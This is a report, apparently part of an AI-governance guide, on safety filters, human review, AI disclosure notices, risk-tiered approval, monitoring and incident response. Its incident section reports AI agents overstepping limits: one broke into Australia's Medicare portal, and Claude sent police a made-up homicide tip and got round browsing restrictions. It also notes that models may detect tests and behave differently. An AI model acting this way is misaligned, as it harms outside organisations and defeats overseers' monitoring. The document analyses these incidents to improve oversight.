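| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 5.7% |

OpenAI calls the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 a slight regression in safety. It may be a good trade if the filters catch the extra unsafe answers, but not if they miss the same problems the model misses. The percentages apply to test prompts, some from people trying to make the models fail, so they do not measure how often customers are refused.

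### Delay and computing cost

Filters also take time and computing power. Anthropic's earlier filter added about 23% to the computing needed to run the model. A cascade needs less, because a quick check screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a better check that uses more computing power. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, which used a quick first step to rule out most candidates.

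In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second check on everything. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check because a flag leads to the second check instead of a refusal. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the compute further. With a probe as the first check, the final system used less than one-fortieth of the compute of the single filter the team started with.

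Other designs also vary widely in cost and speed. *PGuard* (2026) reports that running a second large model as a filter can multiply the cost of serving text by 2.7, while a detector built into the main model adds about 4%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a filter that writes out its reasoning, which took about 10 seconds, with one that gives only a verdict, which took 68 milliseconds. The faster filter was also more accurate on replies but did worse on images.

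Uber's delay is about a fifth of a second if the filter reads both the request and the reply, so a customer would hardly notice it. A ten-second delay would be too long in a chat about a toaster, but it wouldn't matter for an insurance claim that a handler will read the next day. The insurer can therefore use slower, more careful checks on the decisions that matter most.

### Deciding, checking and signing

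Companies often say a process has "human review" without explaining what the human does. The reviewer may decide for herself after studying the evidence, perhaps with help from the AI. She may check the AI's recommendation against the evidence, with the power to change it. Or she may just sign off on the recommendation without looking at the evidence.

All three look the same in a record marked "approved by claims handler", so the insurer has to look at the conditions of the work. A handler with 40 proposed refusals in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, which may be enough to check a short file but not one of more than 100 pages. If the insurer's software shows that she opened the original documents in only three of the 40 cases, she signed the other 37 refusals without checking those documents.

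An insurer can't easily judge a human reviewer by how many of the AI's recommendations she changes. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even a perfect reviewer will change only one in a hundred. A better test is to give her closed cases whose summaries contain known mistakes. If she catches 16 out of 20, the insurer can reasonably assume that she misses about a fifth of such mistakes.

The insurer's pricing tool would stay in the EU's high-risk tier even with real checking, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

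### Why reviewers agree with wrong advice

A reviewer adds protection only if she does not repeat the AI's mistakes, and automation bias makes her more likely to repeat them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two results of this bias, following wrong advice and missing a problem because the system did not point it out. A claims handler who relies on a summary that leaves out an operation makes the second kind of mistake.

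Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the first kind in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten scans were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
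|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiment may overstate the problem in hospitals, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would accept and no patient depended on the answers. But a system that is almost always right may make people even less watchful.

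Other studies differ on how common automation bias is. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. In studies where experts did tasks from their own work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so a company should not assume its specialists are immune.

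Researchers can separate automation bias from ordinary error by recording a person's judgement before and after they see the system's advice. They then count how often the person abandons a correct first judgement for the system's wrong one (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026). The insurer could use the same method on closed claims to see whether its handlers do this.

### What makes review work

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people used advice from a simulated AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. People followed wrong advice less often with these methods than when the system simply showed its advice with an explanation. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the methods that helped them most. A company that chooses its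 review software by asking staff which version they prefer may therefore choose one that is less effective at reducing over-reliance.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. The insurer could make checking easier by linking every sentence of a claims summary to a page in the file. This would help a handler spot an invented diagnosis, but not an operation the summary left out, because the links cover only what the summary includes. To find omissions, she has to look through the file herself, ideally noting the main treatments before she opens the summary.

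*Stuck on Suggestions* reports that some studies found people relied on AI more under time limits, while others found they relied on it less. Extra time therefore does not guarantee careful review, although a handler with no time to open the file cannot check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias also seems to vary with the task, the screen design and whether people are accountable for the result.

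For the claims summariser, effective review would mean that the handler:

- has the original documents and enough time to read them;
- records her own view of a proposed refusal before she sees the AI's;
- can overrule the AI without asking a manager or missing a target;
- regularly gets test cases with known mistakes, and learns which ones she missed.

This is too expensive for every claim, so the insurer should keep it for proposed refusals. If handlers also had to approve small, routine payments, they would spend most of the day agreeing with correct recommendations and get little practice at noticing wrong ones.

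### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The notice is the cheapest of the seven safeguards. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, people must learn no later than their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, and the notice must be clear and easy to distinguish. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. A retailer whose chatbot is called "Emma" and has a photograph of a smiling woman should not rely on the exception for cases where it is obvious that the system is an AI.

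A notice can change what people do. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls from either a person or a chatbot. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was not human, it sold as much as the company's skilled staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who now talk to chatbots every day may react less strongly. But it shows why a business might want to hide that its caller is a chatbot, and why a law that requires disclosure is useful.

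Notices seem to do less to make people sceptical of what they read. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written the text, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Most of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved people's opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

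The two experiments measured different things. Customers can hang up when they learn that a caller is a machine, but readers may still find an argument convincing after learning that a machine wrote it. A notice therefore does more to protect people's choice of whether to deal with AI than to protect them from its mistakes. Even if Air Canada's website had labelled its chatbot as AI, Jake Moffatt would have lost the same money unless the label had led him to check the fare rules.

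The retailer could add a warning that the chatbot sometimes gets deadlines wrong, with a link to the returns policy beside every answer about returns. It could test whether the link helps by showing it to half of its customers for three months and comparing how many in each half miss the deadline.

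## Approving uses without needless delay

A retailer can test a link beside its chatbot's answers while customers keep using the chatbot. A company that holds back a new use for review also delays its benefits. The delay is needless when the benefit lost by waiting exceeds the harm the review prevents.

Suppose two of the health insurer's tools would each save staff time worth €2,000 a week. A full review of either takes six weeks, so waiting for it costs €12,000 per tool. Reviewing the claims summariser would reveal that it leaves facts out of long files, and would prevent €60,000 of harm. Reviewing the drafting assistant would prevent only €500 of harm, because an employee already checks every letter. The insurer should review the summariser in full and let staff start using the drafting assistant without waiting for a full review.

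The same comparison works for part of a review. If the first two weeks of work on the summariser prevent €57,000 of harm, and the last four prevent €3,000 but cost €8,000, the last four are needless. Time a proposal spends in a queue prevents no harm. But the people who gain from a quick start may not be those who suffer from a mistake. Saved staff time does not compensate a claimant who loses the money for an operation, so the insurer should not decide on the totals alone.

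### Estimating what a delay costs

When a harmful use of AI is approved, a customer is hurt and someone's signature is on the approval form. The harm from a needless delay is much harder to see, because a claimant doesn't know that she would have been paid two weeks earlier if the use had been approved sooner. Reviewers who expect blame for harmful approvals but not for delays have a good reason to ask for one more document. The insurer could correct for this by showing the estimated weekly benefit on every proposal awaiting review.

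Estimates of that benefit often come from surveys. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), the average covers only the scientists who reported a net saving, and nearly half of them spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output. Most of the study's authors work at Google, which sells AI.

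People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from their own projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. People can also underestimate the savings. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this result with a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which programmers finished a standard task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%.

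Those trials used older tools. When METR (2026) repeated its experiment, beginning in August 2025, returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result rules out a slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. In addition, 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

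Time saved is also an imperfect measure of value gained. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. People may be using AI for tasks that it makes quicker but that were never very important.

A company can still use such figures if it treats them as a range. Over a six-week delay, a team of 20 scientists would lose 840 hours if each could have saved seven hours a week, and 120 hours if each could have saved one. If the reviewer would make the same decision at both ends of the range, the company doesn't need a better estimate.

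### From proposal to decision

A company with many proposals could organise the work as follows. The time limits are only examples.

1. Keep an inventory of every use of AI, including tools that staff already use without permission. They are more likely to declare them if the company promises not to punish them.
2. Ask for a short intake form that covers the purpose, users, people affected, inputs, outputs and autonomy, along with the expected weekly benefit. Xavier would also classify public-sector uses by how reversible their errors are.
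3. Give the use a provisional tier within two working days. The tier is provisional because the form may be wrong.
4. Let low-risk uses start if they fit a pre-approved pattern, such as "an employee drafts a letter in the company's chatbot, enters no medical records and checks the text before sending it".
5. Give medium-risk uses a light review, in which one person checks the description, the data and the usual safeguards.
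6. Give high-risk uses a full review by legal and security staff and by people who do the work in question, with tests on old cases.
7. Set a deadline for each decision, such as ten working days for a light review and thirty for a full one.
8. Let both the applicant and the reviewer take a dispute to a senior manager who has no stake in the project.

A pre-approved pattern saves time because the company reviews it once and many employees then rely on it. Those employees would all repeat any mistake in it, so each pattern deserves a full review, even though every use under it is low-risk.

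The company also has to decide what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline. A low-risk use can start without the review. For a high-risk use, a missed deadline should never count as approval, because an applicant could then get approval by submitting a confusing file late on the last day. The proposal should instead go to the senior manager, who has to find somebody to finish the review.

### What sorting saves and what it misses

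Suppose the insurer receives 300 proposals a year and a full review takes 40 hours. Fully reviewing every proposal would take 12,000 hours. Sorting them first reduces the work by 84%.

| Route | Proposals | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved pattern | 180 (60%) | 1 | 180 |
| Light review | 90 (30%) | 6 | 540 |
| Full review | 30 (10%) | 40 | 1,200 |
| All | 300 | | 1,920 |

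If a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, the insurer needs one full-time reviewer and some part-time help instead of seven or eight people. More than 60% of the remaining work goes to the 30 riskiest proposals.

The saving depends on the provisional tiers, which people sometimes get wrong. If 5% of the 180 fast-tracked uses are high-risk, nine high-risk uses go unreviewed. The insurer could audit a random fifth of the fast-tracked uses, or 36. It should expect to find about two of the nine (9 ÷ 5 = 1.8), but there is a 13% chance that it finds none, so a clean audit would be weak evidence that no high-risk uses had been missed.

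Catching all nine would take far more work. The table is based on the assumptions that an audit takes as long as a light review and that reviewers recognise every high-risk use they examine.

| Extra check on the 180 uses | Extra hours | High-risk uses found | Hours per use found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit one in five | 216 | about 2 | 120 |
| Light review of all | 900 | 9 | 100 |
| Full review of all | 7,020 | 9 | 780 |

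At €100 an hour, the light reviews would cost €10,000 for each high-risk use found and the full reviews €78,000. Even the full reviews would be worth the money if a missed use did as much damage as the welfare office's benefit tool without its caseworkers' checks. Neither type of review would be worth it if a missed use did €5,000 of harm. The insurer needs to know how many uses were missed and how harmful they are, and the audit is the cheapest way to begin finding out. An audit can also reveal a shared cause. If both of the uses it finds are claims tools that staff described as "internal", the insurer can search the other 144 entries for that word and rewrite the question.

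Some applicants will deliberately give wrong answers on the form. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that the cost of complying with the EU AI Act gives firms a reason to avoid as many of its requirements as they can while obeying its letter. An employee has a similar reason to describe a tool as harmless if doing so leads to a one-hour route instead of a 40-hour one. The applicant should therefore supply the facts, and somebody outside the project should choose the tier.

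### Saying yes with conditions

Reviewers can often approve part of a proposal, or approve it for a limited time. The main options are a pilot, a narrower scope, a staged release, verified access and a regulatory sandbox.

A company needs to write down a pilot's exit criteria before the pilot starts. The insurer might give the claims summariser to ten handlers for eight weeks, and stop the pilot if more than 1% of the summaries leave out an important fact. In the earlier example, the tool left one out in 0.5% of short files and 5% of long ones. In a pilot with 400 files of each kind, the insurer would expect two faulty summaries of short files and 20 of long ones, a difference easily large enough to show that the tool does worse on long files.

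METR's trials are a good model for measuring the benefit of AI in such a pilot. The insurer can choose at random which claims handlers process with AI, and time the work instead of asking them whether it felt faster. It should do this early, because handlers who have used a summariser for a year may not want to work without it. METR's second trial became hard to interpret because many programmers were so used to AI that they felt this way.

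The pilot will probably lead to a narrower scope. The insurer could approve the summariser for files of up to 100 pages and keep developing it for longer ones. Anthropic narrowed the scope by subject when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a block on most biology questions.

In a staged release, a company offers the product to a few people first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full one in November. OpenAI could not take back a version once people had downloaded it, but the retailer can switch off its chatbot at any stage. However, small stages reveal only common faults. If the retailer offers its chatbot to 5% of customers, it will see about 10,000 conversations in a year, and a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 may not appear at all.

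Verified access gives specialists who prove their identity and purpose fewer restrictions than the public. Anthropic offers it to researchers in fields that its biology filter still restricts, such as virology. The company therefore doesn't have to either block everyone or trust everyone, but the checks can shut out a competent researcher who has no well-known employer. They also need their own deadline so that they don't delay specialists' work.

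In a regulatory sandbox, companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016. Under the AI Act, each EU country should have at least one for AI by 2 August 2027, according to European Parliament Research's timeline. The rules for the insurer's pricing tool begin to apply only four months later, so the insurer will have little time to benefit if its country opens a sandbox just before the deadline. There will also be an EU-level sandbox. The trade group ACT notes in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that its value depends on the entry requirements and what participants get, neither of which was fully specified in August 2026.

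### Bans and use without permission

A company that cannot review proposals in time may be tempted to ban generative AI altogether. Italy's block on ChatGPT was a very short test of a ban. The country's data protection authority imposed it on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted it later that month after OpenAI responded.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria, France and Spain. They used public records of more than 36,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, from the four working days before the ban and the four after it. The ban had no significant effect on overall output, but Italian programmers closed fewer "issues", which are reported bugs and other tasks. The chance that a programmer closed one on a given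 day fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%.

The results differed by experience, which the economists judged by the age of each person's GitHub account. Less experienced programmers produced more during the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think that ChatGPT may have given these users code with errors they could not spot, though they acknowledge that it may only have been a distraction. Either explanation suggests that restricting a tool can sometimes help its users. But today's models write much better code than ChatGPT did in 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a ban now.

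People still cite a much larger figure from the study's first version. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, April 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban. That figure covered only software releases, which are rare, by programmers who had listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their output showed no significant fall, and the 2024 paper replaces this version. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban, so the evidence that the ban reduced output is mixed.

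There is better evidence that people got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy after the ban, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. GitHub Copilot also remained available, so these studies measure the effect of losing one chatbot rather than all AI help.

Employees get round company rules too. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. In June, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned AI tools, and that some admitted to entering confidential data. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) gave the same proportion three days earlier, possibly from the same survey.

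Vendors probably paid for these surveys. TechRadar, which published all three articles, tags the October one with Ricoh, which sells office technology, and Udinmwen's with PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures. Both firms may gain if managers worry about uncontrolled technology. The exact percentages deserve little trust, but the practice is probably common, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot.

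A company may have rejected an unapproved tool or simply not reviewed it yet, and the surveys do not show how much unapproved use results from slow approval. The two cases need different remedies. If the insurer's claims handlers paste medical records into their own chatbot accounts while a summariser waits for approval, the delay has caused harm as well as lost time. The insurer could immediately offer an approved chatbot for work without personal data and ban employees from pasting records elsewhere. Employees would then have less reason to break the rule, and the insurer could enforce a narrower one.

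### What compliance costs

The law adds costs that no internal process can remove. Most published estimates of these costs are for providers of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, and they were made in different years using different assumptions.

*Red Teaming AI Policy*, citing earlier work, gives a ceiling of €400,000 for some systems, which is higher than the 2021 Commission study's estimate of €216,000 to €319,000. It also gives a ceiling of 17% of development costs, which can be far from €400,000. For a system that cost €500,000 to develop, 17% is €85,000. Development would have to cost about €2.4 million for 17% to reach €400,000.

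Industry's cost estimates are also high. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, which put annual operating costs at €300,000, certification at more than €200,000 and staff at €100,000. The association represents companies that would have to pay these costs. The certification figure may not apply to every product, because the Act lets providers assess their own systems, without an outside body, for most uses listed in Annex III, including insurance pricing.

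ACT also cites costs of hundreds of thousands of euros for each high-risk product, but that figure comes from the Commission's own assessments, so it does not independently confirm them. All these estimates are uncertain because most of the technical standards were still missing in late 2026. They also cover only costs, so they cannot show whether the rules are worth having.

A fixed compliance cost is hardest to recover on products with few customers. If a vendor spends €300,000 on compliance and sells its pricing tool to 100 insurers, it can recover the money by charging each €3,000. With three customers, it would have to charge each €100,000 and might not launch the tool.

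Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, writes that the 2026 amendment aims to fix problems with implementation and reduce the regulatory burden. The European Commission had warned that delays in standards and national authorities could significantly raise the cost of compliance. ACT objects that postponing a deadline does not reduce what a company eventually pays. Both are partly right. The tests and documents will cost much the same in 2027, but a company that had to finish them before the standards appeared might have had to do some of the work twice.

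### When speed turns review into a formality

Critics of fast approval fear that deadlines will turn review into a formality. A reviewer with three days left and pressure from a director may approve a tool she doesn't understand, and the signed form will make the tool look safer than it is. The people who set the deadlines may also be the keenest on speed. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over security controls for AI. The survey measured attitudes rather than the quality of reviews, but the worry is reasonable.

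Slow approval processes can also become formalities. If the insurer has 1,920 hours for reviews and divides them equally among all 300 proposals, each gets 6.4 hours. A tool that sets health premiums would then receive less than a sixth of the review time it gets when the insurer sorts the proposals first. Approving the drafting assistant quickly frees time for a longer review of the pricing tool.

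This reply fails if managers use the saved hours to cut the number of reviewers, or if they push more and more proposals onto the fast route. The insurer can make that harder by setting deadlines for a decision, not for approval, and by barring people from shortening the full review of their own projects. Someone also has to be clearly in charge. Xavier warns that public bodies swing between using AI too little and experimenting without control when responsibility for it is diffuse.

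A company can also test whether its reviewers catch faults. Once or twice a year, somebody outside the review team could submit a proposal with a serious fault hidden in the documents, such as a claims tool whose test results leave out long files. If the reviewers approve it on time without asking questions, the deadline is too short or nobody is reading the documents.

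## Monitoring, incidents and moving a use to another tier

Even a reviewer who spots every planted fault has to choose a tier for a use before anybody depends on it. Her choice rests on a forecast of who will use the system, what they will use it for, how often it will be wrong and how much harm a mistake will do. That forecast can be wrong even if nobody changes the software. Suppose the insurer put its customer chatbot in a low tier because it expected general questions about cover and forms. If a third of customers instead ask whether the insurer will pay for an operation next week, some will book or cancel treatment because of the answer.

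More testing before launch would only partly solve this. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers work in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may give different answers to the same request. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

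### What to watch after launch

The insurer could watch five things on its claims summariser.

| What to monitor | What the insurer records | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Missing facts in a random sample of summaries | The summaries are getting worse |
| User behaviour | How often handlers open the original documents before refusing a claim | Handlers now sign refusals without checking |
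| Complaints | Appeals and phone calls, each traced back to a summary | Rare faults that the sample missed |
| Model updates | The model version behind each summary, and its results on a fixed set of old files | A new version is worse at this task |
| Drift in use | The share of long files, new languages and new departments | People use the tool for work that nobody reviewed |

A small sample of outputs reveals only large changes. If an update raised the share of summaries missing a fact from 1% to 2%, the insurer would probably not notice by reading 100 of them.

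| Summaries checked | Faults that raise an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 1% | Chance of an alarm at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 or more | 8% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 16 or more | 5% | 84% |

Checking 1,000 summaries takes 200 hours at 12 minutes a file. The insurer could check that many after each major model update and 100 a month the rest of the time, combining the monthly results to look for slower changes.

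Complaints take less work to collect than a sample and can reveal faults too rare to show up in one, but they are a poor measure of how common a fault is. A participant in one of NIST's workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A claimant who never saw the summary of her file can't complain that it left out her operation. The insurer also won't see what staff do with chatbots on their own phones, which other participants called a real obstacle.

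NIST (2026) lists how often to monitor as an open question, along with whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) proposes continuous monitoring and quarterly audits for the most serious category of problems, which includes discrimination and safety failures, and quarterly checks with a yearly audit for the mildest. The paper did not test these intervals. A fixed interval also doesn't account for how much a system is used. In a month, the retailer's chatbot has about 17,000 conversations and the welfare office's tool summarises about 40 files. It makes more sense to check after a set number of uses, and whenever the model, the users or the connected tools change.

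### How privacy limits monitoring

To monitor the insurer's chatbot, somebody has to read what customers wrote about their illnesses. Rao and colleagues collected warnings that activity logs may contain personal data a company cannot legally share without consent, and that a vendor's privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Another warning they collected is that removing names doesn't always help, because the time and details of an activity can identify the person.

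The insurer could have software count the subjects customers raise and have staff read only a small sample of conversations, with names removed. The counts would show that the use has drifted if, for example, 4% of conversations concern surgery, but they wouldn't show whether the answers were right.

The same conflict affects how long to keep records. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days has less data that could be stolen, but it cannot investigate a complaint that arrives in the third month. The insurer could keep the summary and model version for every refused claim until the appeal deadline passes, and delete routine chatbot conversations much sooner.

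### What NIST found missing

For their report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops in spring 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described basic gaps:

- no trusted standards for how to monitor, and little agreement on what to measure;
- no performance baselines, or thresholds at which a deviation should lead to action;
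- too few reliable correct answers to compare outputs with;
- no clear plan for what to do once somebody finds an anomaly;
- little sharing of incidents between companies, and public databases that each use their own criteria.

The report is a collection of opinions, so it cannot show how many companies have each problem. The workshops also predate many of the agents now in use. But the list is credible, and a company can close several of the gaps by itself. The insurer already has a baseline omission rate of 0.5% for short files from its pilot. It could set a threshold of 1% for those files and name the manager who must act when a sample exceeds it. The insurer cannot create an industry standard alone, so it will still not know whether 0.5% is good or bad for the industry.

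Incentives are harder to fix. Participants said companies had little reason to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. An insurer that publishes its omission rate may look worse than a competitor that has never measured its own.

### Responding to an incident

Suppose a claimant phones the insurer to ask why it refused to pay for a hip operation, and the handler finds the surgeon's letter in the file but missing from the summary. A good response has six steps.

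1. **Detect.** The handler reports a possible incident, without first having to prove that the AI caused it.
2. **Contain.** The head of claims stops all refusals that afternoon. Payments continue, because a missing fact there does the claimant no harm.
3. **Tell those affected.** The insurer writes to everyone it has refused since the last clean check, explains that it is rereading their files and gives a number for urgent cases.
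4. **Investigate.** Staff compare model versions and find that the latest one skips scanned letters.
5. **Repair.** The insurer returns to the previous version, rereads the refused claims and pays the ones it got wrong. It adds scanned letters to its test files.
6. **Report.** It tells the developer, which can warn other customers, and any authority that the law names.

The third step should not wait for the fourth, because a claimant who has postponed her operation needs to know about the problem long before the insurer understands its cause.

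The law sets some deadlines. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to notify the authority of a breach of personal data. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include grave harm to health or property and violations of fundamental rights. Since the claims summariser isn't high-risk under the Act, the insurer would have to set its own deadline.

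### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

Two incidents in 2026 show which of these steps take longest. In the first, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved data that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

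In the second, Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a made-up tip. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip marked as spam in their records, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

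| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or model acts | 19 June | 18 July |
| The company finds out | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| The company tells the organisation affected | 10 September, at least 29 days later | 7 October, 9 days later |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

(The date on which Anthropic found the tip comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and the date on which it told the police from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).)

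The total delays are almost the same, but Anthropic took longer to detect its incident and OpenAI took longer to tell anyone. Detection was slow because both companies found the events by searching old records. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs.

Such searches can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search of about 141,000 records that found three cases in which the company's models had got into outsiders' systems during security tests. A fourth came to light only when staff were assembling records to share with METR, the testing organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A quick scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found nothing else as serious. Anthropic published that result on 9 September,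 19 days before it found the false tip. A search for break-ins can easily miss an invented witness, so a company needs to know what kinds of misconduct each search can detect.

OpenAI's slowness in telling Australia is harder to excuse. It sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed it about 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email was sent. In Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, the prime minister blames OpenAI for the delay. The company deserves most of the blame, although the government added more than a week to it. If OpenAI had kept to a 72-hour limit from 12 August, the agency would have known at least 26 days earlier, leaving less time for anyone else to find the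 same weakness.

A company that is reluctant to alarm a government before confirming an incident can send a short warning that says the facts are uncertain. It can then phone the agency's head of security to make sure somebody has read the warning.

Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company is also changing the model's training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model's instructions forbade logins, purchases and destructive submissions but did not rule out sending forms. This suggests a simpler additional fix, a technical block on sending any form, which would have stopped the tip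 however the model read its instructions.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, reached restricted data or got round limits on its own browsing tool. In most of these, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic told the agencies concerned, briefed the White House and judged the effects minimal. The police account supports that judgement for the tip, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word for the other cases because it did not name the organisations involved.

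Both incidents are also failures of classification. Neither agent was part of a product, so a company that assigned tiers only at launch would never have classified them. But an internal test that sends a model to other people's websites can affect those people, much as the insurer's "internal" summariser affects claimants. Developers should therefore assign tiers to their own tests, based largely on the agent's permissions.

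### Acting against accounts that break the rules

Monitoring sometimes reveals that the person using a system is the problem. A developer or deployer can respond in steps:

- a warning, when the breach may be a misunderstanding;
- a limit, such as blocking one subject or slowing the number of requests;
- a ban, for serious or repeated breaches;
- an appeal, which somebody other than the original reviewer decides;
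- a published report, so outsiders can see how the company uses these powers.

An employee who asks the insurer's chatbot to rank job applicants probably needs a warning and a better tool. The insurer should ban someone who uses twenty accounts to collect other customers' policy details, because an early warning would only help that person hide. The ladder should therefore let a company skip steps when the harm could be severe.

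If one customer misuses a retailer's chatbot, the model's developer sees bad requests from the retailer's account but can't tell which customer sent them. It might suspend the account and cut off every honest customer. The retailer can reduce that risk by assigning each customer a random code and attaching it to their requests. The developer can then report the code linked to the misuse without learning who the customer is.

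There is little public information about enforcement. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that many organisations do not monitor for breaches of their terms of service, and earlier research they reviewed found little information on how developers respond to violations or whether they allow appeals. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. That figure shows some enforcement, but not how many networks the company missed or how many innocent users it banned.

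Appeals alone don't show how many bans were wrong. If a company bans 10,000 accounts, 300 owners appeal and 60 win, it knows of 60 wrongful bans. The other 9,700 owners may have broken the rules, or may have given up and gone to a competitor. The company would learn more by having a second reviewer recheck 200 bans chosen at random. If the reviewer found eight mistakes, the company could estimate that about 4% of its bans, or 400, were wrong.

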